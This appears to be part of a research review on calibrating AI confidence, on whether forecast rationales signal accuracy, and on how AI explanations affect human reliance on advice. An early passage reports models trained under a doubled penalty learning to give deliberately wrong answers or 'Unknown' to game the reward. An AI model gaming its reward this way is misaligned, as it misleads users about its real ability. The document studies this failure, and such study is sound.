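The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, so overstating or understating that chance lowers its average score. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.49, while stating 95% gives 0.43.

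Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both ways. In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last three rows are for models trained on the document questions and tested on six other question sets.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary reward | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
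| Questions about documents | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Maths | Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | AUC | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar questions | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | AUC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy, and confidence scores that had been useless for telling right answers from wrong ones became moderately useful. Asking the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error on the document questions from 0.37 to 0.34. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and officials will often ask unfamiliar questions. On maths, a separate model trained to grade the answers was also better at separating right ones from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78.

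If the penalty counts double, an honest model's expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model then does better on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. On the hardest of a set of document questions, a model trained only to be correct got 21% right, compared with 20% under the single penalty and 10% under the double penalty. With the Brier penalty alone and no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero, and models learned to give answers like "Unknown".

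Other developers have struggled to get the method to work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt with a larger model whose stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%, though the runs were only lightly tuned. A likely cause, described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that the model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. If it never states 60%, it can't learn that 60% would have received a higher reward. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

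Forecasts of a fixed event avoid one of these problems. A model can deliberately get a trivia question wrong, but it can't choose whether the central bank cuts rates, so a plain Brier score already rewards honest probabilities. Confidence in the forecast is harder to train, because no outcome shows how solid the basis for a 70% forecast was. A developer could ask the model how much it expects its forecast to change over the next month, then score its answer against the actual change.

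## Does a written rationale show how accurate a forecast is?

A good confidence score helps people tell which forecasts to rely on, and a written rationale might do the same. If accurate forecasts come with recognisably better reasons, reading the rationale can help an official judge a forecast's accuracy even when the forecaster has no scored record. Otherwise, the official may still catch a factual mistake, but an impressive rationale is no reason to believe the forecast.

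### Scoring 55,463 rationales

The main evidence comes from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a study by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as the resumption of six-party talks with North Korea, and could add their reasons.

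The tournament produced 424,764 rationales, but many explain nothing ("Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times). Karvetski and colleagues kept only the first rationale each person wrote on each yes/no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words.

Karvetski and colleagues then described sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted whether each would be associated with accuracy, error or neither. "Statistical reasoning", for example, means using past cases or data to estimate how likely the event is. The language model GPT-4o scored every rationale on each pattern as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), at a total cost of about $400.

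Ten patterns appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, so Karvetski and colleagues dropped them. They combined the other fifty into one score using LASSO, a type of regression that weights each pattern by how well it predicts accuracy and gives zero weight to those that add little. In their main test, they fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, taking each fifth in turn. In later tests, they fitted the weights on older forecasts and applied them to newer ones.

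The accuracy of a single forecast is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's. The crowd's forecast is the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts by other people. If the crowd's forecast is 10%, the forecaster's is 20% and the event doesn't happen, the result is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A forecaster's accuracy is their average performance over a season compared with other people on the same questions.

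### What the composite score predicted

Karvetski and colleagues ran four studies. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| Study | Predictor | Single forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Main test | Composite score | .19 | .51 |
| | Older text-analysis software | .06 | .39 |
| 2. From one season to the next | Composite score | .16 | .55 |
| | Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
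| 3. Rationales that people had rated | Composite score | .23 | .50 |
| | Average human rating | .07 | .40 |
| 4. New questions from 2025 | Composite score | .16 | .46 |
| | Average human rating | .19 | .33 |

A correlation of .19 is weak. If both measures followed bell curves, then of two forecasts, the one with the better-scoring rationale would be more accurate about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of .51 for forecasters, the one of two with the better-scoring rationales would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

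Luck explains much of the difference, because it strongly affects the score of a single forecast but partly averages out over many questions.

The second study compares written rationales with forecasters' track records. For judging a forecaster, the previous season's accuracy was clearly better than the composite score (.70 against .55). For judging a single forecast, the composite score was slightly better (.16 against .13), perhaps because the rationale is about that forecast, while the record is only about the forecaster, who can have a good record and still make a careless forecast.

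Karvetski and colleagues also tried using the scores to improve a crowd forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept the ten or twenty that ranked highest. The clearest gains came from choosing people by their past accuracy or by the average quality of their rationales. Choosing forecasts by their individual rationales helped little, especially when the crowd forecast was a median, which already limits the influence of outliers.

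### Which patterns went with accuracy

Agreement between the forecast probability and the reasons given for it had the largest positive weight. For example, a rationale full of doubt doesn't fit a forecast of 98%. Verifiable facts, concrete detail and attention to the time left before the deadline were also associated with accuracy.

Expressions of extreme confidence, gut feelings, vague generalities, oversimplification and one-sided evidence were all associated with lower accuracy. Accurate forecasters were also less likely to ignore precedent. Of the 23 patterns that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 did so in the predicted direction.

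The individual weights are harder to interpret. "Extreme confidence", which includes saying that an event will or won't happen, had the largest negative weight for single forecasts. "Inevitable or impossible", which sounds nearly the same, had the second-largest positive weight. When patterns overlap this much, a regression can give them misleading weights, so a checklist based on the weights would be unwise.

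Three of the sixty patterns resemble the disclosures that people who want reasons ask for:

- **Drivers:** "Causal reasoning" appeared in 77% of rationales, while statistical reasoning appeared in only 19%. Causal reasoning had a small negative weight once the other patterns were taken into account.
- **Confidence:** "Levels of confidence" means saying how sure one is of each step in an argument. It was one of the ten patterns that were too rare to analyse.
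- **Indicators:** "Conditions to update" means naming future events that would change the forecast. Karvetski and colleagues expected it to go with accuracy, but LASSO gave it zero weight for both forecasts and forecasters. In an ordinary regression with all fifty patterns, its coefficients were −0.002 and −0.009, which are practically zero.

The last result is only weak evidence against asking for indicators, because a forecaster can name excellent indicators and still make a poor forecast. The measure for single forecasts also doesn't count later updates, although people who named indicators did no better on the measure for forecasters, which does count them.

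### Bad forecasts are easier to spot than excellent ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. In the lowest group, the average forecast's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's. That is about the difference between forecasting 37% and forecasting 10% for an event that doesn't happen. In the third-lowest group, the gap was 0.04.

After that, accuracy improved little as rationales got better, by only 0.01 between the fourth and sixth groups and 0.02 between the seventh and ninth. Forecasters showed a similar pattern, although their accuracy kept rising more noticeably in the upper groups.

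An official can therefore use a rationale to screen out weak forecasts. A rationale that is vague, one-sided or inconsistent with the number is some reason to trust the forecast less. But if two forecasts both come with sensible reasons, the official can tell very little about which is better from which rationale is more impressive.

### People give too much credit for length

The composite score is a statistical tool, but most officials will just read the rationale. In the tournament's last season, forecasters who had already made a forecast on a question rated the usefulness of other people's rationales for it on a five-point scale, guided by a checklist of good forecasting habits. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales.

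The average rating correlated only .07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with .23 for the composite score. Raters recognised many of the right features, liking facts and disliking gut feelings, but they gave far too much weight to length. Ratings correlated .62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), although length correlated −.03 with the accuracy of these forecasts. Raters also hardly penalised extreme confidence, the feature that most strongly predicted lower accuracy.

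In the main study, people who generally wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate (.24), but a particular forecast was no more likely to be right when its rationale was longer.

The comparison is partly unfair to the raters because they saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability, and the composite score's most important positive pattern depends on comparing the two. But averaging helped the raters, since each rationale's rating was the mean of about 11 people's ratings. Individual raters often disagreed (the average correlation between two raters was .33), so one official reading alone would probably do worse than the average rating.

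GPT-4o might also have had an unfair advantage because its training data could include the outcomes of questions from 2011–2015. The fourth study removed this problem by using 42,809 rationales for questions that resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's training data ended. The composite score, which was not refitted, still correlated at .16 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

This time, human ratings did slightly better, at .19. The raters judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, which may be a better question than how well it follows a checklist. Their ratings also still separated better forecasts from worse ones in the middle and upper groups, where the composite score did so only slightly. So people can sometimes recognise good forecasts from the reasons given, although their ratings still correlated with length at .53. The composite score was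 still better for judging forecasters.

### Does this carry over to AI?

Karvetski and colleagues studied rationales by people, many of whom wrote a sentence or two and sometimes admitted to guessing. A language model can easily produce a page of relevant facts and balanced arguments for any forecast. Most of the useful signal in the human rationales came from the bottom third, so it disappears if nearly all of a system's rationales would rank above that third. Length becomes even less informative when a model can add paragraphs so easily.

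People can also learn to write better rationales without forecasting better. The tournament randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received it with 199 who didn't. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, but over three seasons the two groups were almost equally accurate. An AI developer who rewarded a model for good-looking rationales might also improve its rationales without making its forecasts much more accurate.

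Some evidence suggests that AI explanations look good even when the answer is wrong. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about data series. A second model rated how well the system's reasoning supported its answers, giving an average of 4.90 out of 5 when the answer was right and 4.43 when it was wrong. Few readers would take a score of 4.43 as a warning that the answer was wrong.

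In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older language models had to explain an automated agent's demonstrably wrong actions. Two of them fluently justified the action in 16 of 20 cases, and the third did so in 19 of 20. The figures they cited were correct, so an official who checked every number would have found no mistake.

*TRACE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It scores the structure of a model's arguments, and across 273 pairings of models and benchmarks, the average score correlated with accuracy at .74. Reasoning length had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy. But these correlations use averages over whole benchmarks, none of them about forecasting, and models may argue better on easier tests. They don't show that a reader could pick out the wrong answers within one test.

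In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a language model scored the reasoning of five AI forecasters from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how they used sources and whether the probability followed from the argument. Human raters largely agreed with its scores on a sample of 170 forecasts.

| Model | Reasoning score | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
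| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

Of the five models, the most accurate also had the best reasoning, and the least accurate had the worst. Gemini came second on reasoning but fourth on accuracy, though the middle three Brier scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance. A comparison of only five models is weak evidence. It also bears on which system to choose, and doesn't show an official who already has a system which of its forecasts to doubt.

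*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that. The researchers gave six models questions about past events, with access only to news from before a simulated forecast date. Some versions of the system could search the news, some had to draw a diagram of causes, and some did both. Another AI system then used later news to reconstruct what had led to each outcome. The researchers checked how many of the five most important events each diagram contained, and what share of the forecaster's sources also appeared in the reconstruction.

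| What the forecaster used | Measure | Right forecasts | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | Important events included | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search only | Relevant sources | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and diagram | Important events included | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and diagram | Relevant sources | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Right and wrong forecasts had almost equally good grounds unless the system both searched and drew a diagram. Even then, the link between good grounds and accuracy varied by model, and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes cited more relevant sources when it was wrong. Forecasts were right 64% of the time with search and a diagram and 69% with search alone, so adding the diagram didn't improve accuracy.

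The reconstructions were also rough, and human reviewers accepted only 68% of the events they checked. More importantly, these comparisons can't be made until the outcome is known, which is too late to help the official. A more useful test would apply Karvetski and colleagues' method to thousands of forecasts from one AI system and score each rationale before the outcome. It would also need to check whether the rationale adds any information beyond the probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that one model's answer was largely predictable before it had written any reasons.

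## Do reasons help people accept good advice and reject bad advice?

Showing people the reasons for a forecast could improve their decisions even if an impressive rationale is weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. Readers might notice mistakes in the reasons for wrong advice and reject it more often. But if the reasons only make advice more persuasive, people will follow more bad advice as well as more good advice.

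Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone had outperformed both the people and the best human-AI team in those studies, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three sets of questions. People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations did not improve their decisions further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

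Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found an exception with mazes. When the AI's explanation highlighted a route through the maze, people could trace the route much faster than solve the maze themselves, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. Most experiments since then have used explanations written by language models. These explanations are more fluent than the highlighted words and charts of earlier systems, but they are not always easier to check.

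### Explanations and sources for factual questions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

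| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, which is the effect explanations are meant to have. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

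But people clicked on a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. The sources were mostly accurate and relevant, yet most people who clicked still accepted the wrong answer.

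Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. So the contradictions put some readers off, but most accepted the answer anyway.

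Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When the AI was wrong, people said they would ask one 65% of the time if it gave no explanation or sources, but 28% of the time if it gave an explanation. An official who is satisfied by a rationale may not ask the question that would have exposed the mistake.

### Medical students and an AI diagnosis

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested explanations on 257 clinical-year medical students in China. Each student read 15 real cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and could revise their probabilities. The researchers randomly chose which students also saw the clinical reasoning behind the advice. They measured accuracy as the probability a student gave to the true diagnosis.

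In the abstract of their paper, Khanna and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Their main results table shows larger effects, a 6.3-point gain and a 4.9-point loss. Both sets of figures imply a net gain, because the AI was usually right. They put that gain at 3.2 points, but the figures in the abstract imply about 1.9.

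The averages conceal large differences between students who had started out right and students who had started out wrong:

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Final accuracy, no explanation | Final accuracy, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations did the most good for students who needed correcting and the most harm to students who had been right. But wrong advice did a lot of harm even without an explanation. The students in the second row had given the true diagnosis a probability of about 80% before they saw the advice. The advice alone lowered this to 36%, and an explanation lowered it by another 14 points.

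The net gain is also less impressive than it looks, because overconfidence can raise this measure of accuracy. Suppose a student relies only on an AI that is right 73% of the time. If they put 73% on its diagnosis and split the rest evenly among the other diagnoses, the true diagnosis gets an average probability of 55%. If they put 100% on the AI's diagnosis, the average rises to 73%, although the student is now far too confident. Their expected payment would fall from 1.55 to 1.46, because the students' payments depended on squared errors, as the Brier score does. Khanna and colleagues estimate that students did treat the AI as more reliable than it was. When it was right, they updated as if its accuracy were 84% without an explanation and 88% with one.

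In a comparison especially relevant to forecasts, some students saw a single diagnosis from the AI and others saw probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities assigned the true diagnosis a probability of 18.2%, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single diagnosis. With explanations, these figures fell to 11.6% and 7.3%. Seeing probabilities made students more cautious about wrong advice, but explanations removed nearly half of that advantage.

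### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

One argument for giving reasons is that they help an official combine a forecast with private information, such as a tip that a board member now opposes a rate cut. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested a very similar claim.

In one study, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company would hire, based on ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, both the person and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the person also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest effect on the outcome. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. People made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Depending on the group, they saw no reasoning,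 one line of reasoning, or three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone made good use of the extra rating, but people who saw the AI's reasoning benefited less from the rating. They deferred to the AI more, even though they knew exactly what it had left out and had already committed to their own answer.

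The gain was probably smaller partly because people started from better decisions. The AI was more accurate than people when both had the same information, so agreeing with it more would have improved the first 20 decisions and left less room for improvement in the next 20. The drop of two or three points may therefore overstate how much worse the final decisions were. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that reading the reasoning helps people combine a forecast with their own knowledge more skilfully. They may also need help with the arithmetic, such as a way to enter the missing fact and see a revised forecast.

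People may also defer to an AI that explains its answer because they feel less responsible for the outcome. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half of them saw which features had influenced the AI's estimate. This made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were, other things being equal, less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either belief abandoned right answers more often. The study randomised only the explanations and measured the beliefs in a survey after the task, so people's choices may have shaped their beliefs rather than the reverse. A minister who has to defend a decision in parliament might also feel more responsible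 than someone guessing car prices online.

### More persuasive explanations

If explanations work mainly by persuading people, more persuasive ones should increase reliance further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o. The prediction came alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

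Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The somewhat persuasive explanation had a similar but weaker effect, and reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because readers noticed that it was overdone.

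A later exploratory analysis showed why extra reliance hadn't produced extra accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so this difference shrank. This happened even though participants learned the right answer after every decision, which officials rarely do.

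Even the neutral explanations in this experiment increased reliance on wrong advice, so rewriting rationales in a more sober style won't solve much.

### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results for two kinds of task. In the visual puzzles, the solver picks the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes from eight options. The verbal questions are about the logic of a short argument and come from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

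In the first experiment, 27 people worked on up to 16 puzzles each. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap marking the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
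| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. This is the "persuasion paradox" of the title. However, people had already answered twice by the time they saw the explanation and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. They also followed the AI too little. They ended up getting fewer than half of the puzzles right, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, twice as often as they were on their own.

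In the second experiment, 100 people solved ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group worked without AI and got 24.6% right. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles in every other group. People who saw only its answer got 53.5% right, and people who also saw a heatmap got 55.0%. A third experiment used the same design for the logic questions, with 80 people in four groups of 20. The table gives the other results from both:

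| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

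On the logic questions, AI explanations helped people accept right answers and recover from wrong ones. Only the group with these explanations was more accurate in the third experiment than the AI, which got 60% right. On the puzzles, people with AI explanations recovered from wrong answers less often than any other group, including people who saw probabilities.

The evidence from the puzzles is weak. Each group had 20 people who each saw four wrong answers, so the recovery rates rest on 80 decisions per group. Because each person made four of them, they count for less than 80 independent decisions. People given explanations recovered 13 times and people given probabilities recovered 30 times, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.055). The groups also solved different puzzles, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised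 network, and the researchers picked ten puzzles for each system so that it would get six right. The wrong answers may have been easier to spot in one group than in the other.

Cohen and colleagues changed their paper's title and conclusion between versions. In one version of the abstract, they write that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors on the puzzles. That wording is too strong because the difference might be due to chance.

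The 24-point gain in accuracy on the logic questions is much better supported (p < 0.001, despite the small groups). The gain in error recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. No group answered the logic questions without AI, so the experiment can't show how much people contributed themselves.

Cohen and colleagues think the two tasks differ because readers have to work hard to turn a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, whereas an explanation of a verbal argument is already in words. That's plausible, but the explanations for the logic questions were also unusual. The prompt asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences on every answer choice, not just its own answer, so people could compare the explanations for each option, much as they would with Miller's evaluative AI. The experiment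 therefore doesn't show that arguing only for the AI's answer would have worked as well.

The best score on the puzzles, 69.5%, came from a rule that Cohen and colleagues applied afterwards to the answers of the group that saw probabilities. The rule accepts the AI's choice if its probability is more than ten percentage points above the next option's, and otherwise uses the person's answer. Nobody worked under this rule, but the score suggests that people could be more useful if they saw only the cases where the AI was unsure.

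### When more agreement is an improvement

As with Ana and Ben, whether it pays to accept more advice of every kind depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation adds *x* percentage points to accuracy when the AI is right and takes away *y* points when it is wrong. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, the average change in accuracy is:

change = a·x − (1 − a)·y

This is positive when *a* is greater than y / (x + y). The table applies the formula to the experiments that report both effects, including the one-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested on exam problems:

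| Experiment | Effect when the AI is right | Effect when it is wrong | Explanations help if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanation | +13.6 | −3.8 | 22% of the time |
| Kim and colleagues, no sources | +11.0 | −4.6 | 29% |
| Khanna and colleagues | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
| Kim and colleagues, with sources | +6.5 | −8.7 | 57% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | +26.7 | +20.0 | Always |

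An AI that is right 80% of the time would exceed every one of these thresholds. Explanations make decisions worse when the AI is wrong, which for a good system is a minority of cases, so it is misleading to conclude from such experiments that explanations make decisions worse overall.

But if explanations help only by making people agree more, an organisation could gain even more by simply using the AI's answer. The medical students gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 68% without explanations and 71% with them, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On the factual questions, people without sources got 44.5% right without an explanation and 47.7% with one, but would have got 50% by always agreeing with the AI. People did better than the AI when the factual questions came with sources, getting 52.6% right without an explanation and 51.5% with one. They also did better on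 the logic questions, where people with AI explanations got 72.5% right and the AI got 60%.

The thresholds also give all mistakes equal weight. If being misled by a wrong diagnosis is five times as bad as ignoring a right one, the threshold for the medical students rises from 44% to about 80%, and an AI that is right 73% of the time is below it. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town would want to know which kind of mistake the explanations make more likely.

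### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Each of these experiments covers only one or two tasks, but a meta-analysis can show whether the pattern holds more widely. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

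People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. In one of the studies, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the same researchers found accuracies of 55% for people, 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

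Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to any of this. The analysis doesn't justify Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers focus less on both, because it mostly compares experiments that differ in many other ways, such as the task and the participants. It also averages over all kinds of explanation. If highlighted maze routes help and highlighted words in a review don't, the average effect could easily be near zero.

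Their later meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers newer systems. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. As of October 2026, the analysis included 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier one. The overall results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

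This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result, because we would expect the same improvement if explanations simply made people agree more with an AI that is usually better than they are. To rule that out, explanations would have to help people outperform both the AI alone and people alone. The paper reports no such effect, but only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how well the AI did alone, so there was much less data to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the comparison as exploratory. They tested many overlapping features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests.

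### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes an explanation for the mixed results. It argues that reasons improve decisions only to the extent that they let the reader verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer hardly matters for a single decision.

Mazes are the clearest case. Finding a route may require trying many dead ends, but checking a highlighted route only means following it to the exit. If it runs through a wall, the reader can throw it out and solve the maze themselves. Suppose the AI is right a share *a* of the time, the person is right a share *h* of the time alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. With perfect checking, the person accepts every right answer and solves the rest unaided:

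accuracy = a + (1 − a)·h

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, together they are right 94% of the time. Even a bad AI is useful under these conditions. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

Most explanations don't let readers check the AI's answer in this way. An AI that classifies a film review as positive might highlight praise for the special effects, but the review may still end by calling the film terrible. Sometimes an AI also gives a bad reason for a right answer, and the reader wrongly rejects the answer.

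Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanations did, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with AI did not beat both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The perfect split is impressive but a little suspicious, because the results were already known when Fok and Weld sorted the tasks, and they could easily have judged an explanation checkable because it had worked.

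Later experiments are a fairer test of the idea that reasons help when people can use them to check the advice, and several are consistent with it. A paragraph about a student's study habits can't verify a prediction that the student will pass a course, and such paragraphs didn't improve accuracy in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. An explanation of a diagnosis can correctly list a patient's symptoms without showing that the diagnosis is right, because several diseases may share those symptoms. A link to a reliable source can settle a factual question, and Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers while explanations increased it.

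The logic questions are harder to classify. Bansal and colleagues tested written explanations of LSAT questions and found no benefit, and Fok and Weld counted them among the explanations that can't be verified. Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit with the same type of question. One of Fok and Weld's predictions may explain the difference. They imagine an AI that names the nearest of three exits from a maze. They think showing the route to that exit wouldn't help much, because the reader can't tell whether another exit is closer, but showing the shortest route to each of the three would. ChatGPT's comments on every answer choice resemble the three routes. But the expert explanations also covered the wrong choices (Bansal and colleagues wrote those parts themselves, because the preparation guide explained only the right answers), and they raised accuracy by only 7 points, so covering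 every choice may not be enough.

The visual puzzles fit this hypothesis less well. If an explanation says that each row contains one more triangle than the row above, a reader can check this against the grid in seconds, yet people still recovered from few errors. Checking may be harder than it looks when the explanation is in words and the puzzle is in pictures. But if researchers decide how checkable an explanation is only after seeing whether it helped, no result could disprove the hypothesis. A better experiment would first time how long people take to confirm or refute an answer with each explanation, then test whether the explanations that allow faster checking lead to better decisions.

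A checkable explanation doesn't help people who don't check it. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source, and participants usually accepted wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself. Fok and Weld partly allow for this, since they expect the effort of checking and people's willingness to think hard to matter too. Judging whether an explanation is verifiable therefore has to include how likely a busy reader is to verify it.

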